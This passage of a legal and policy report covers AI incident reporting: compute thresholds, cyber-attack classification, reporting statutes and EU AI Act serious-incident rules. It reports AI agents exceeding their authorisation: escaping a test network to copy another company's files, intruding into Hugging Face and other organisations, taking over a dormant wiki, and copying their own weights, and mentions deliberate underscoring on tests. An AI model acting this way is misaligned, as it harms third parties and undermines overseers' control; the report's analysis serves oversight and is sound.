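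| Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which is enough | Has no cost threshold |
| Update thresholds and standards regularly | Allows updates but sets no timetable |

The first principle would close the distillation gap, since the student's total would include the teacher's compute. The second would open another gap, because a company could train someone else's open model further and count only the compute it added. Casper and colleagues reason that anybody can already use the open model, and that its training compute is often impossible to trace. They would make an exception for anything the same developer had released recently, such as in the previous six months, so that it could not publish a half-finished model and restart the count. They also define a developer to include companies in a formal partnership, which would cover companies A and B if they had agreed to build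 the model together.

The exemption for safety work is hard to apply. Erben and colleagues oppose it for training because the same techniques can make a model both safer and more capable. Casper and colleagues recognise the problem and would require a justification that an auditor can check.

Some proposals would leave part of the compute uncounted. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends excluding abandoned branches of development, which Casper and colleagues regard as a loophole. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the research linking compute to performance is about pre-training, and that later stages are too small to matter and too frequent to keep measuring. In the cases they knew of, fine-tuning usually took around 1% of pre-training compute and at most about 14%, apart from one small robotics model.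 Their claim about size is weaker now, because DeepSeek-R1 spent about 20% of its compute on later stages, according to Erben and colleagues, and reasoning training has grown quickly since.

### Whether developers avoid the threshold on purpose

The examples above show that a developer could build a capable model and keep its official compute count low. A low count does not show that the developer was trying to avoid the law, because the same techniques have ordinary commercial uses. Distilled models are cheaper and faster to run, and companies would make them even if no threshold existed.

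Efficiency also improves for reasons unrelated to regulation. Erben and colleagues describe a school mathematics test on which models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80%. With better training data, researchers raised the score of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 45% to 68%, using about 2% more compute than its original training. Such a small model is far below any legal threshold, so nobody had a reason to hide its compute. As these methods spread, models with a given capability fall below a fixed threshold without anyone intending it.

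A threshold may also affect what developers choose to build. A company might plan a training run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to avoid the duties that start at 10²⁵. That would be lawful, unlike training a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and reporting a lower figure.

There is little evidence that any developer has done either. The main example in Casper and colleagues is DeepSeek-V3, whose direct development cost DeepSeek put at under $6 million. That figure left out the cost of R1, the more powerful model that V3 had learned from. The example shows how narrow accounting can make a model look cheap, but the figure was a published cost, and Casper and colleagues do not allege that DeepSeek was trying to stay below a legal threshold. Erben and colleagues considered whether developers might hide compute by combining one large model with several slightly smaller ones, and found no evidence that the practice would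 become common.

Outside estimates of training compute are too rough to settle the matter. Internal planning documents would be better evidence because they could show whether the developer chose its compute budget with the threshold in mind. Erben and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, who might disclose such documents. They also suggest that regulators look for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. This could reveal an understated count, but it would also flag models trained on the outputs of a stronger model, so a regulator would need to see the developer's compute records before drawing a conclusion.

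### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute as an initial filter for choosing which models regulators should look at. They agree that it is a poor measure of risk, and they would leave decisions about safeguards to more precise tests. An initial filter has to be inexpensive and usable early. Developers can estimate compute before they train a model, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model's design. Because more compute costs more, the filter mostly selects companies that can afford to comply.

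One argument for compute thresholds is that they are difficult to evade, because a developer that uses less compute will generally get a worse model. This argument was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. It still holds for two models built in the same way, but a developer can now make up for a smaller training run by training on a strong model's outputs or by using more compute when the model runs.

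Their defence also works better for safety evaluations than for incident reports. An evaluation can correct the mistake when a filter lets in a harmless model, but if the filter leaves out a dangerous one, nobody runs the evaluation that would have revealed the danger. The EU's power to designate models partly remedies this, but SB 53 has no equivalent.

An evaluation is expensive even if nothing goes wrong, whereas a duty to report incidents costs relatively little until one occurs. So there is a good case for a lower compute threshold for incident reporting than for evaluations. The EU currently uses 10²⁵ for both, and California's reporting duty starts at the same 10²⁶ as its risk assessment requirements.

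### Other coverage tests

A law could test what a model can do instead of how much compute went into it. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose combining scores from several benchmarks into one measure of general capability. A statistical method would set the weight of each benchmark, and the enforcement authority would choose a reference model to mark the threshold. This would cover a capable student model however little compute its developer used.

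But a capability test can only be run after the developer has trained the model. It also has to be updated, because a test on which every strong model does well can no longer distinguish between them. o1 already scored 95% on one of the benchmarks that Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest, a set of mathematics problems. They recommend an update every six months, along with measures to stop companies from deliberately scoring badly. The authority would also have to decide how much computation and which tools to allow during the test, since both affect the score.

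A threshold could also be based on the number of users. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a proposal from a study for the Commission. Providers would report usage figures that most of them already collect, and a model that reached millions of people could face additional oversight. Heim and Koessler object that nobody knows the number of users before release, so it cannot serve as an early filter. This matters less for incident reporting, because most harm to the public happens after release. A test based on users would still miss an accident during internal testing, or a dangerous model with a few thousand customers.

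A threshold could also move with the frontier. Erben and colleagues discuss setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. They warn that developers would find it hard to plan, and that leading laboratories could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose. A rising threshold could also remove older models from incident reporting while people still use them. Suppose the largest run uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP this year and 2 × 10²⁷ next year, in line with the fourfold annual growth of recent years. The threshold would rise from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, and a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would drop out of coverage after a year, even if more people were using it than before. A law could prevent this by keeping a model covered for as long as it remains in use.

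The remaining option is to apply a test to the company. Epoch AI suggests that regulating organisations would make the exact definition of compute less important, and Goemans and colleagues include it among the approaches that should supplement rules for individual models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the state's revenue test as a way to direct compliance towards the largest AI companies. That test only narrows the law, so it doesn't bring in smaller models.

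The July 2025 draft of SB 53 came closer to closing the distillation gap, because its reporting duty also covered a large developer's smaller models, including those distilled from the large one. The developer would have had to calculate the compute for its largest model but not for every smaller one. The draft would not have covered a start-up that had built something dangerous on an open-weight model, or companies A and B, because neither had trained a model above the threshold on its own. To cover them, a law would still need a test based on the model itself, such as its capabilities or number of users.

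## Deciding whether an event is an attack, an incident or neither

Once a company knows that a law covers its model, it has to classify the event. Lawyers have argued about how to classify computer intrusions for much longer than AI incidents, and they use several definitions at once. After a single break-in, diplomats may ask whether it was an "armed attack", prosecutors whether it was a crime, and regulators whether it was a "significant" incident. Each label has its own threshold and leads to a different kind of scrutiny.

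### Force and armed attack under the UN Charter

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from using force against each other. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". The state behind an operation may therefore have broken the Charter if the operation was a use of force, and the victim may have the right to use force in return if it was an armed attack.

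Both articles date from 1945, before computer networks existed. In the Lieber Institute's *The Evolution of Cyber Jus ad Bellum Thresholds*, the lawyer Michael Schmitt recalls that NATO governments' lawyers were unprepared to say whether the 2007 cyber operations against Estonia amounted to an armed attack. Schmitt later directed the Tallinn Manual, an influential but non-binding guide to international law on cyber operations. Under the manual, a cyber operation is a use of force if its "scale and effects" are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one. Relevant factors include how severe the harm is, how quickly and directly it follows, and whether the operation is military in character.

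Most states regard an armed attack as an especially grave use of force, although the United States holds that any illegal use of force justifies self-defence. According to CCDCOE's *Self-defence*, part of an online guide from a NATO-affiliated research centre, a cyber operation clearly qualifies as an armed attack only if it seriously injures or kills a number of people or does significant damage to property. France would also count considerable economic damage, and it accepts that several smaller cyberattacks could together cross the threshold. Singapore has suggested that a long outage of critical infrastructure might be enough.

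The label "armed attack" also brings a reporting duty. A state that uses force in self-defence must immediately report it to the UN Security Council, and the International Court of Justice has said that failing to report may suggest the state did not believe it was defending itself. Governments have been reluctant to use the label for cyber operations. In 2019 France observed that no state had yet categorised a cyberattack against itself as an armed attack.

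### "Attack" in the law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, has a separate definition of attack. This law applies only during an armed conflict and limits how each side may fight, whichever side started it. A 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". Under the Tallinn Manual, a cyber operation is an attack if it could reasonably be expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects.

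Whether an operation counts as an attack depends on its expected effects, including indirect ones. CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* gives the example of an operation against an electricity network that cuts off a hospital's power and kills patients in intensive care. Before launching an attack, commanders must check that the target is military and weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, as the proportionality rule requires. That rule does not apply to operations below the threshold, but commanders must still take constant care to spare civilians.

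Espionage usually falls below the threshold for an attack because copying a file injures nobody and leaves the original intact. Germany and Costa Rica state that intruding into a network and copying data is not an attack. France takes the same view of intelligence-gathering, which accounts for much of its military cyber activity. Governments that spy this way have an interest in keeping it outside the definition. Pakistan comes closest to disagreeing, because its definition covers operations that undermine the "confidentiality, integrity, and the availability" of critical civilian infrastructure, including health services. But copying breaches only confidentiality, so it may not qualify if the definition requires all three.

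Operations that disable a system or delete data are more disputed. In *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, Biggio and Kastelic (2026) counted governments' published positions.

| Question | Yes | No | Undecided or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an operation be an attack if it disables a system without physical damage? | 12 states | 6 states | 6 states |
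| Is digital data an "object" that the law can protect? | 7 states | 2 states | 2 states |

Israel requires physical damage for an event to count as an attack. France also counts disabling a system, even temporarily, if the victim has to act to restore it. Most governments have no published position on either question, and some published positions are ambiguous. New Zealand's, for example, refers to physical damage, "including loss of functionality, equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". CCDCOE lists New Zealand among the states that accept loss of function, while Biggio and Kastelic place the same sentence with the stricter positions because they think "loss of functionality" means permanent loss.

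The status of data matters because, if data is a protected object, deleting it destroys that object. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that leaving essential civilian data, such as medical records, unprotected would create a serious gap. Suppose an intruder gains access to a hospital's records of patients' blood groups during a war. Copying the records would not normally be an attack. Deleting them would be an attack for states that treat data as an object. For other states, it would be an attack only if the intruder could expect physical harm to follow. Altering the records would probably be an attack under either approach, because doctors could be expected to give patients the wrong blood.

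These rules on attacks do not apply in peacetime. CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage* quotes the Tallinn Manual's position that spying by a state does not in itself breach international law, though the method might. An operation without force could still violate the victim state's sovereignty or amount to unlawful intervention in its affairs, according to CCDCOE's *Use of force*. The spies usually break the victim state's criminal law.

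### Computer crime and intent

Computer-crime law has a much lower threshold for harm. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), the main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), covers obtaining information from protected computers without authorisation as well as damaging them. An intruder who copies a hospital's records can therefore commit a crime even if every machine keeps running. To sue, a victim usually has to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, which can include the cost of investigating the break-in.

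Intent is the harder condition to establish. The CFAA's offence of obtaining information applies to someone who "intentionally" gains access without authorisation. Intent is seldom hard to prove when a person breaks in to steal data, but an AI agent can break in without anyone having told it to.

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to solve a security exercise on an isolated network. The agent finds a way out and copies files from an unrelated company because they contain the answer. The access was unauthorised, but the engineer did not intend the intrusion, and a prosecutor cannot charge the agent because it is not a legal person. A prosecutor might have a case if someone at the engineer's company knew about the intrusion and let it continue. Without evidence of that, the intrusion could be an act the law forbids even though nobody had the state of mind the crime requires.

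This problem has already arisen. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) discusses OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face and a similar one from Anthropic, whose models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* concludes that the CFAA would ordinarily prohibit such conduct by a human, but that its application is uncertain when no individual directed the conduct. Law firms cited in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* say that no court has decided how to establish intent in such a case.

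Authorisation can be disputed too. In March 2026 a federal district court ordered Perplexity to stop its browser agent from helping people shop on Amazon. Users had asked for the agent's help, but Amazon had not authorised its access. An appeals court ruled in August that Amazon was unlikely to succeed, so a user's permission may matter more than the first decision suggested.

A victim could instead sue for negligence, which requires a failure to take reasonable care but no intent to break in. The Independent Tribune notes that as intrusions by AI agents become more common, victims may find it easier to argue that a company should have foreseen the next one. Published incident reports would provide some of the evidence for that argument, so companies have another reason to be cautious about what they disclose.

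### Significant, substantial and material incidents

Most cyber reporting laws require an organisation to report an incident because of its consequences, regardless of intent. The cause may be a spy, a criminal or software acting on its own. Three of the most important laws use different adjectives for the threshold.

| Law | Threshold | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU NIS2 Directive | "Significant": severe disruption or financial loss for the organisation, or considerable damage to others | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, including health and digital infrastructure | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 hours |
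| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) | "Substantial": for the regulator to define, within limits set by Congress | Critical infrastructure organisations that the final rule covers | 72 hours after reasonably believing that the incident occurred |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule | "Material": a reasonable investor would probably consider it important | Public companies | Four business days after the company decides that it is material |

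NIS2 covers an incident that is "capable of" causing the listed harm, so a stolen hospital password can qualify before it has shut down the laboratory. The directive also counts non-material damage to other people, which could include the distress of patients whose records have leaked. The European Commission has added specific thresholds for cloud providers and some other digital companies, including a direct financial loss above €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower, and the theft of trade secrets.

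CIRCIA is not yet in operation. Congress passed it in 2022 and left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to write the detailed rule. CISA sent the final version to the White House on 1 October 2026, and it was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Organisations covered by the rule will have 24 hours to report a ransom payment, according to Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026).

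CISA's 2024 proposal listed four kinds of substantial incident: a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability; a serious impact on the safety and resilience of operational systems; a disruption of business; and unauthorised access gained through a compromised supplier. The last has no minimum level of harm, so a minor intrusion through a cloud provider might qualify. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) records objections that the proposed definition would flood the agency with low-impact reports, and the final rule could be narrower.

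The SEC's test protects investors, so the same theft can be material to a small company and immaterial to a large one. Investors would probably care about a theft of records that cost $20 million if the company's annual profit was $30 million, but might not if it was $10 billion. The four-day deadline starts when the company decides the theft is material, not when it discovers the intrusion, but the SEC requires companies to decide "without unreasonable delay".

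A threshold based on disruption would miss most espionage. Under the UK's Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations, operators must report incidents with "a significant impact on the continuity" of an essential service. In England, the health department's thresholds include any excess deaths or casualties, or more than 50 patients at risk of clinical harm. *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (Ali and Hicks, 2026) found that every cyberattack that met these thresholds in 2024 was ransomware, which locks an organisation's data until it pays. The thresholds for digital service providers also cover a loss of confidentiality that affects more than 15,000 UK users. A cloud company might therefore have to report the theft of 20,000 people's records when a hospital would not.

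### A theft from a hospital supplier

Suppose a company stores test results for hospitals in the United States and the EU. An intruder, probably working for a foreign government, copies the records of 20,000 patients. The intruder changes nothing, and every hospital keeps treating patients as normal.

The answers depend partly on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the US health privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA).

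| Law | Does the theft meet the test? | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| UN Charter | No, since copying records has no effects comparable to force | None |
| Law of armed conflict | No, since there is no armed conflict and copying is not normally an attack | None |
| CFAA | Yes, if a person intentionally broke in | No duty to report, but prosecutors can investigate |
| NIS2 | Probably, if the supplier or hospital is covered and the leak could cause patients considerable damage | Early warning within 24 hours and fuller notice within 72 |
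| CIRCIA | Probably, for a covered hospital under the 2024 proposal | None until the final rule takes effect |
| SEC rule | Only if the theft is material to a public company | Public disclosure within four business days of that decision |
| GDPR | Yes, unless a risk to patients is unlikely | The supplier tells the hospital without undue delay; the hospital tells the data protection authority within 72 hours, and also tells patients if the risk is high |
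| HIPAA | Yes, unless there is a low probability that the data was compromised | The supplier tells the hospital; the hospital tells patients, the federal health department and sometimes the media, within 60 days |

The theft is not an attack under either branch of international law, but it could lead to reports to several authorities. Most of the reporting duties that definitely apply come from privacy law, and they apply because the files describe patients. If the intruder had copied the supplier's software designs instead, the GDPR and HIPAA duties would not apply. An EU cloud provider might still have to report the loss of trade secrets under NIS2. In the United States, a private supplier might not have to tell any authority.

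If an AI agent had broken in without instructions, the main change would be in the CFAA row, because intent would be harder to prove. The reporting duties would stay much the same because they depend on what happened to the data. But those duties would fall on the supplier and the hospitals, and none of these laws would require the agent's developer to report the break-in merely because its agent was the intruder.

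A similar theft affected Scotland in 2024. Ali and Hicks found that health boards there filed five reports under the NIS Regulations about a data breach at one supplier, SMS-Teknik, even though the legal threshold for reporting concerns continuity of service. The boards may have suffered some disruption, or they may have interpreted the threshold broadly. Either way, their reports show that the wording of a threshold does not fully determine what organisations disclose.

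### The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its AI coding tool, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic is highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). The group targeted about thirty organisations worldwide, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the work.

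International law on the use of force offers little basis for treating the campaign as an attack, because the intruders stole information and Anthropic described no injuries, physical damage or loss of service. The campaign is easier to classify as a crime than the case of the engineer's runaway agent. People chose the targets and made the main decisions, so they acted with intent even though the software did a large share of the work.

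Responsibility for reporting the campaign is less clear. Anthropic had the widest view of it, but the cyber reporting laws in force at the time mostly applied to organisations whose own systems had been breached, and the intruders had misused Anthropic's product rather than broken into its network. The SEC's rule did not apply to Anthropic because it was a private company, as Infinum's *The Most Dangerous AI Tool Got Breached* notes when discussing a later incident.

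The AI laws probably did not fill the gap. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, which was too late to cover the campaign. Even if the campaign had happened a year later, the data theft might not have met any of the law's triggers. In the EU, a duty to report would have depended on when the model involved went on sale, because older models had a transition period, and on whether the theft met the AI Act's definition of a serious incident.

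Some of the victims may well have had reporting duties. A US federal civilian agency would have had to report a breach to CISA, a public company to disclose a material one, and NIS2 might have covered an EU chemical manufacturer. Anthropic did not name the organisations, so outsiders cannot tell which of these duties applied or whether anyone complied. Most of the roughly thirty targets were not breached, and organisations seldom have to report a failed attempt.

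Separate reports from the victims would also have given regulators a poor picture of the campaign. Each victim could have described the intrusion into its own network but might not have known that an AI system was involved or that the same group had other targets. CISA hopes that its new reporting form will help it connect related incidents, according to Mascellino, but it can connect only the ones it hears about. For regulators to see the whole campaign, a law would have to require the AI developer to report misuse of its model, even if its own systems were unharmed.

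Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with authorities over the ten days after it began investigating. It published its account on 13 November, about two months after detecting the activity. That month, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no published Anthropic framework for reporting serious incidents, though it credited the company with reporting regularly on misuse. A public account of the campaign therefore depended largely on Anthropic's willingness to publish one.

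A different trigger could have changed that. When Gomez and colleagues tested their escalation criteria on a case of AI-assisted, state-sponsored cyber-espionage, the case went straight to escalation. Even then, a company would have to report the facts only if it had a separate legal duty to do so.

### War exclusions after NotPetya

The label can also determine who pays for the damage. In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world and destroyed data on their computers. The United States, the United Kingdom and other governments attributed it to the Russian military. Several victims claimed on their property insurance, and some insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government.

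The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion for losses from NotPetya. Its insurers argued that the exclusion applied because NotPetya was a hostile act by Russia, while Merck argued that the exclusion covered only conventional warfare. A New Jersey court sided with Merck in 2021, noting that insurers had known about state cyberattacks for years without changing the wording. An appeals court agreed in 2023 and held that the exclusion required some involvement of military action, even if a government had caused the harm intentionally.

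Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear the case. Mondelez, a food company claiming more than $100 million, had settled with Zurich in 2022, midway through a trial over a similar exclusion. The decisions in Merck's case are evidence of how judges may read the older wording, but they come from one state and concern particular contracts. They do not establish what counts as an attack in international law or in a reporting statute.

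Insurers responded with a new threshold. In 2022 Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, told its members that standalone cyber policies must exclude state-backed cyberattacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities, even outside a war. The theft from the hospital supplier would probably still be insured under that wording, even if investigators proved that a government was responsible. If the same intruder had shut down hospitals across a country, the insurer would have a much stronger case for refusing to pay.

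## Deciding whether an incident is serious under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires companies to report an incident only if it is "serious". Article 3(49) defines the term by the incident's consequences, so nobody has to prove intent. According to DLA Piper (2025), the definition covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any one of four outcomes, which lawyers call limbs.

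| Limb | Outcome | How severe it must be |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Health | Death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health | Any death counts, but other harm must be serious |
| (b) Infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure | The disruption must be both serious and irreversible |
| (c) Rights | Infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights | The text sets no minimum |
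| (d) Property and environment | Serious harm to either | The harm must be serious |

DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, and that industry has widely criticised them. The Commission gave its interpretation in draft guidance, which it announced in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

### The four limbs

Harm to one person's health can be enough to make an incident serious under the Act, but the Act doesn't say how severe that harm must be. For comparison, EU rules on clinical studies of medical devices count harm as serious if it is life-threatening, causes permanent impairment or puts someone in hospital.

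The infrastructure limb is narrower because it covers only disruption that is both serious and irreversible. Critical infrastructure means the assets and systems that essential services such as electricity, water and healthcare depend on. If an AI system shuts down a regional power grid and engineers restore it two days later, the disruption is serious but not irreversible, so the event does not qualify under this limb. It could still qualify under the health limb if the outage killed someone.

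The rights limb, on its wording, does not require an infringement to be serious. Any infringement of the relevant EU law is enough, and that law includes the GDPR and the bans on discrimination at work. But a company can observe a death or a burnt-out building, while it has to reach a legal conclusion to identify an infringement. A provider that reports under this limb therefore comes close to stating that it or its customer broke the law.

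The fundamental rights criterion may be narrower in practice than it looks. Standard Intelligence's *Serious incident reporting*, a compliance guide, gives two examples, both involving many people: a recruitment system that discriminates by ethnicity or gender across a significant number of applicants, and a credit-scoring system that rejects everyone from particular neighbourhoods.

According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), under the draft guidance the seriousness of harm to property depends on the significance of what was damaged and whether the damage is permanent. For harm to the environment, the guidance refers to existing EU directives, which presume irreversible or long-lasting damage to ecosystems. Article 3(49) doesn't specify whether a purely financial loss is harm to property, but the OECD's definition includes it.

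### Direct and indirect causes

The definition begins with an "incident or malfunctioning", which the Commission interprets broadly. Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance* lists some examples from the draft guidance, including misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. Most such failures harm nobody, so whether one counts as serious depends mostly on the harms listed in the rest of the definition.

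The word "indirectly" covers cases in which a person acts on the system's output. The Commission's draft gives the example of a system that analyses a medical image incorrectly and leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis or treatment that harms the patient. Standard Intelligence explains that this case counts because the output contributed to the harm, even though the doctor made the final decision. Without the word "indirectly", a provider could avoid filing most reports by having a human make the final decision.

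The Act doesn't specify how far an indirect causal chain can extend. If a credit-scoring error costs someone a loan, and the person then loses a business and becomes seriously ill, the provider has to decide whether the error led to the illness. Article 73, which contains the reporting duty for high-risk systems, requires only a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link, not proof.

### Two reporting routes

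Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as AI for recruitment, credit scoring or medical devices. They report to the market surveillance authority, a national product regulator, in the country where the incident occurred. The provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and it may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

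The final deadline for reporting a serious incident runs from the date when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" learns of it. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. The words "where applicable" leave it unclear whose knowledge counts when the deployer learns first. Suppose a hospital learns on 3 June that a patient has suffered serious harm, and tells the provider on 12 June. The provider's fifteen days would end on 27 June if its own knowledge counts, but on 18 June if the hospital's does.

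Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act identifies mainly by training compute. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes their duty to report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules. Article 55 doesn't give a number of days. The deadlines are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily use to show that they comply.

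| Outcome | Article 73 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights | Not listed | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health | 15 days | 15 days |
| Infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days, or 2 if the infringement is "widespread" | 15 days |
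| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

Under the Code, the deadline runs from the date the company learns that its model was involved. After the first report, the company must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Commission has published a reporting template for this route. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, act legal notes.

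The two routes now overlap, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. The July 2026 amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, gave the AI Office sole responsibility for many AI systems built on their provider's own general-purpose model. If such a system is high-risk, its provider must send Article 73 reports to the AI Office instead of a national authority.

### Events without confirmed harm

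A company that has signed the Code has five days to report a breach in which thieves copy a model's weights or the model copies its own weights to an outside server. The deadline applies even if nobody has misused the copy or been hurt.

The theft of a model's weights is much harder to fit into Article 3(49). Copying the weights doesn't injure anyone or shut down infrastructure, and the company still has the original. The definition also refers to an incident "of an AI system", but someone can steal a file from a server without any AI system doing anything. The Code therefore appears to go further than the law it implements.

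That matters most if a company refuses to report a theft. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legal text of the Omnibus, states in its preamble that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a company complies. The AI Office could treat a signatory's failure to report as evidence of poor compliance, but a court might still ask which of the four limbs the theft had met. A provider that never signed the Code could raise the same question from the start.

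Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the Code mentions near misses but the Act does not. Under the Code, a near miss can oblige a signatory to reassess its whole safety framework or to update the model report it gives the AI Office. The AI Office may therefore learn of a near miss eventually, though not through an incident report with a deadline.

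### What applies now

Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September, almost eight weeks late, and took comments until 7 November. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, the law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. As of early December 2026, providers still appear to have only the draft.

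The Omnibus makes it hard to tell when Article 73 starts to apply. It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 73 is in a different chapter. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions the Omnibus did not postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026. Article 73 has therefore formally applied since that date.

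Article 73's duty to report serious incidents probably covers almost nothing yet. The rules that decide which systems are high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, which has not started to apply. The Omnibus also rewrote Article 111(2), which now exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before Chapter III's new dates, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. A regulator could argue that legislators deliberately left Article 73 off the list of delayed provisions, but it would have to explain how a provider could identify a high-risk system before the classification rules apply, and why the exemption did not protect systems already on sale.

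The exemption will also outlast the delay. If a company starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, it may never have to file an Article 73 report about the tool. According to the preamble, the company could keep selling new units of the same model. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The Omnibus removed AI-enabled machines from the direct scope of Article 73 and requires the Commission to write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. An injury caused by an AI-controlled factory robot will therefore fall under those rules.

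For now, most of the AI Act's incident reporting depends on Article 55. According to the law firm WSGR, the AI Office has had powers over general-purpose models since August, including the power to obtain documents, evaluate models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

In September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had reported its models' intrusion into Hugging Face to the AI Office. Neither the AI Office nor OpenAI appears to have published that report, and no other serious incident report under the Act seems to be public. Outsiders therefore cannot see which part of the Act's definition of a serious incident OpenAI relied on.

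Hennis wrote that OpenAI had also filed a second report, about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over and used as a message board, but Euractiv reported ten days later that OpenAI had not. Both draw on the same Commission warning that incident reporting is "not just a tick-box". Euractiv is probably right, because its article is more recent and it had contact with the Commission's spokesperson. Hennis's legal point doesn't depend on whether OpenAI filed the report. Nobody died, infrastructure kept running, and agents' messages on an abandoned wiki are hard to describe as serious harm to property.

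### A wrong medical output

Suppose a hospital uses AI software to read chest scans. The software marks one scan as clear, a doctor relies on that result and sends the patient home, and another doctor finds advanced cancer eight months later.

The definition includes harm that an AI system causes "indirectly", so it can cover harm that resulted from the doctor's decision. The provider must then decide whether the delay caused serious harm, which depends on how far the disease spread in those months and whether earlier treatment would have helped. If the doctor had noticed the error the same day, the patient would have been unharmed and the event would not be a serious incident.

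Even so, the provider in the Commission's example of indirect harm would probably report the patient's injury under medical-device law rather than Article 73. Diagnostic software is normally a medical device, and Article 73(10) limits reports about such devices to breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

The result would be different if the doctor had pasted the scan into a general chatbot. The chatbot might not be a medical device or a high-risk system, but its developer could owe a report under Article 55 if the model presents systemic risk. The Code would allow fifteen days, or ten if the patient died, starting when the developer learned that its model was involved. The developer might never find out, because the link between the conversation and the diagnosis exists only in the doctor's memory and the patient's file.

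### A biased hiring tool

A small bias can be hard to see even when it affects thousands of people. Suppose 20 employers use the same tool to choose whom to interview, and each receives 400 applications from members of an ethnic minority. Without bias, 10% of these applications would lead to an interview, but the tool reduces that to 9%.

| | One employer | All 20 employers |
|---|---|---|
| Minority applicants | 400 | 8,000 |
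| Interviews expected without bias | 40 | 800 |
| Interviews with the bias | 36 | 720 |
| Typical variation due to chance | about 6 | about 27 |

A shortfall of four interviews is within the normal variation for one employer, so no single employer would have reason to suspect the tool. Across all 20 employers, the shortfall of 80 is about three times the typical variation, which is hard to attribute to chance. But nobody could identify the 80 people who would otherwise have got interviews, and the other applicants lost nothing.

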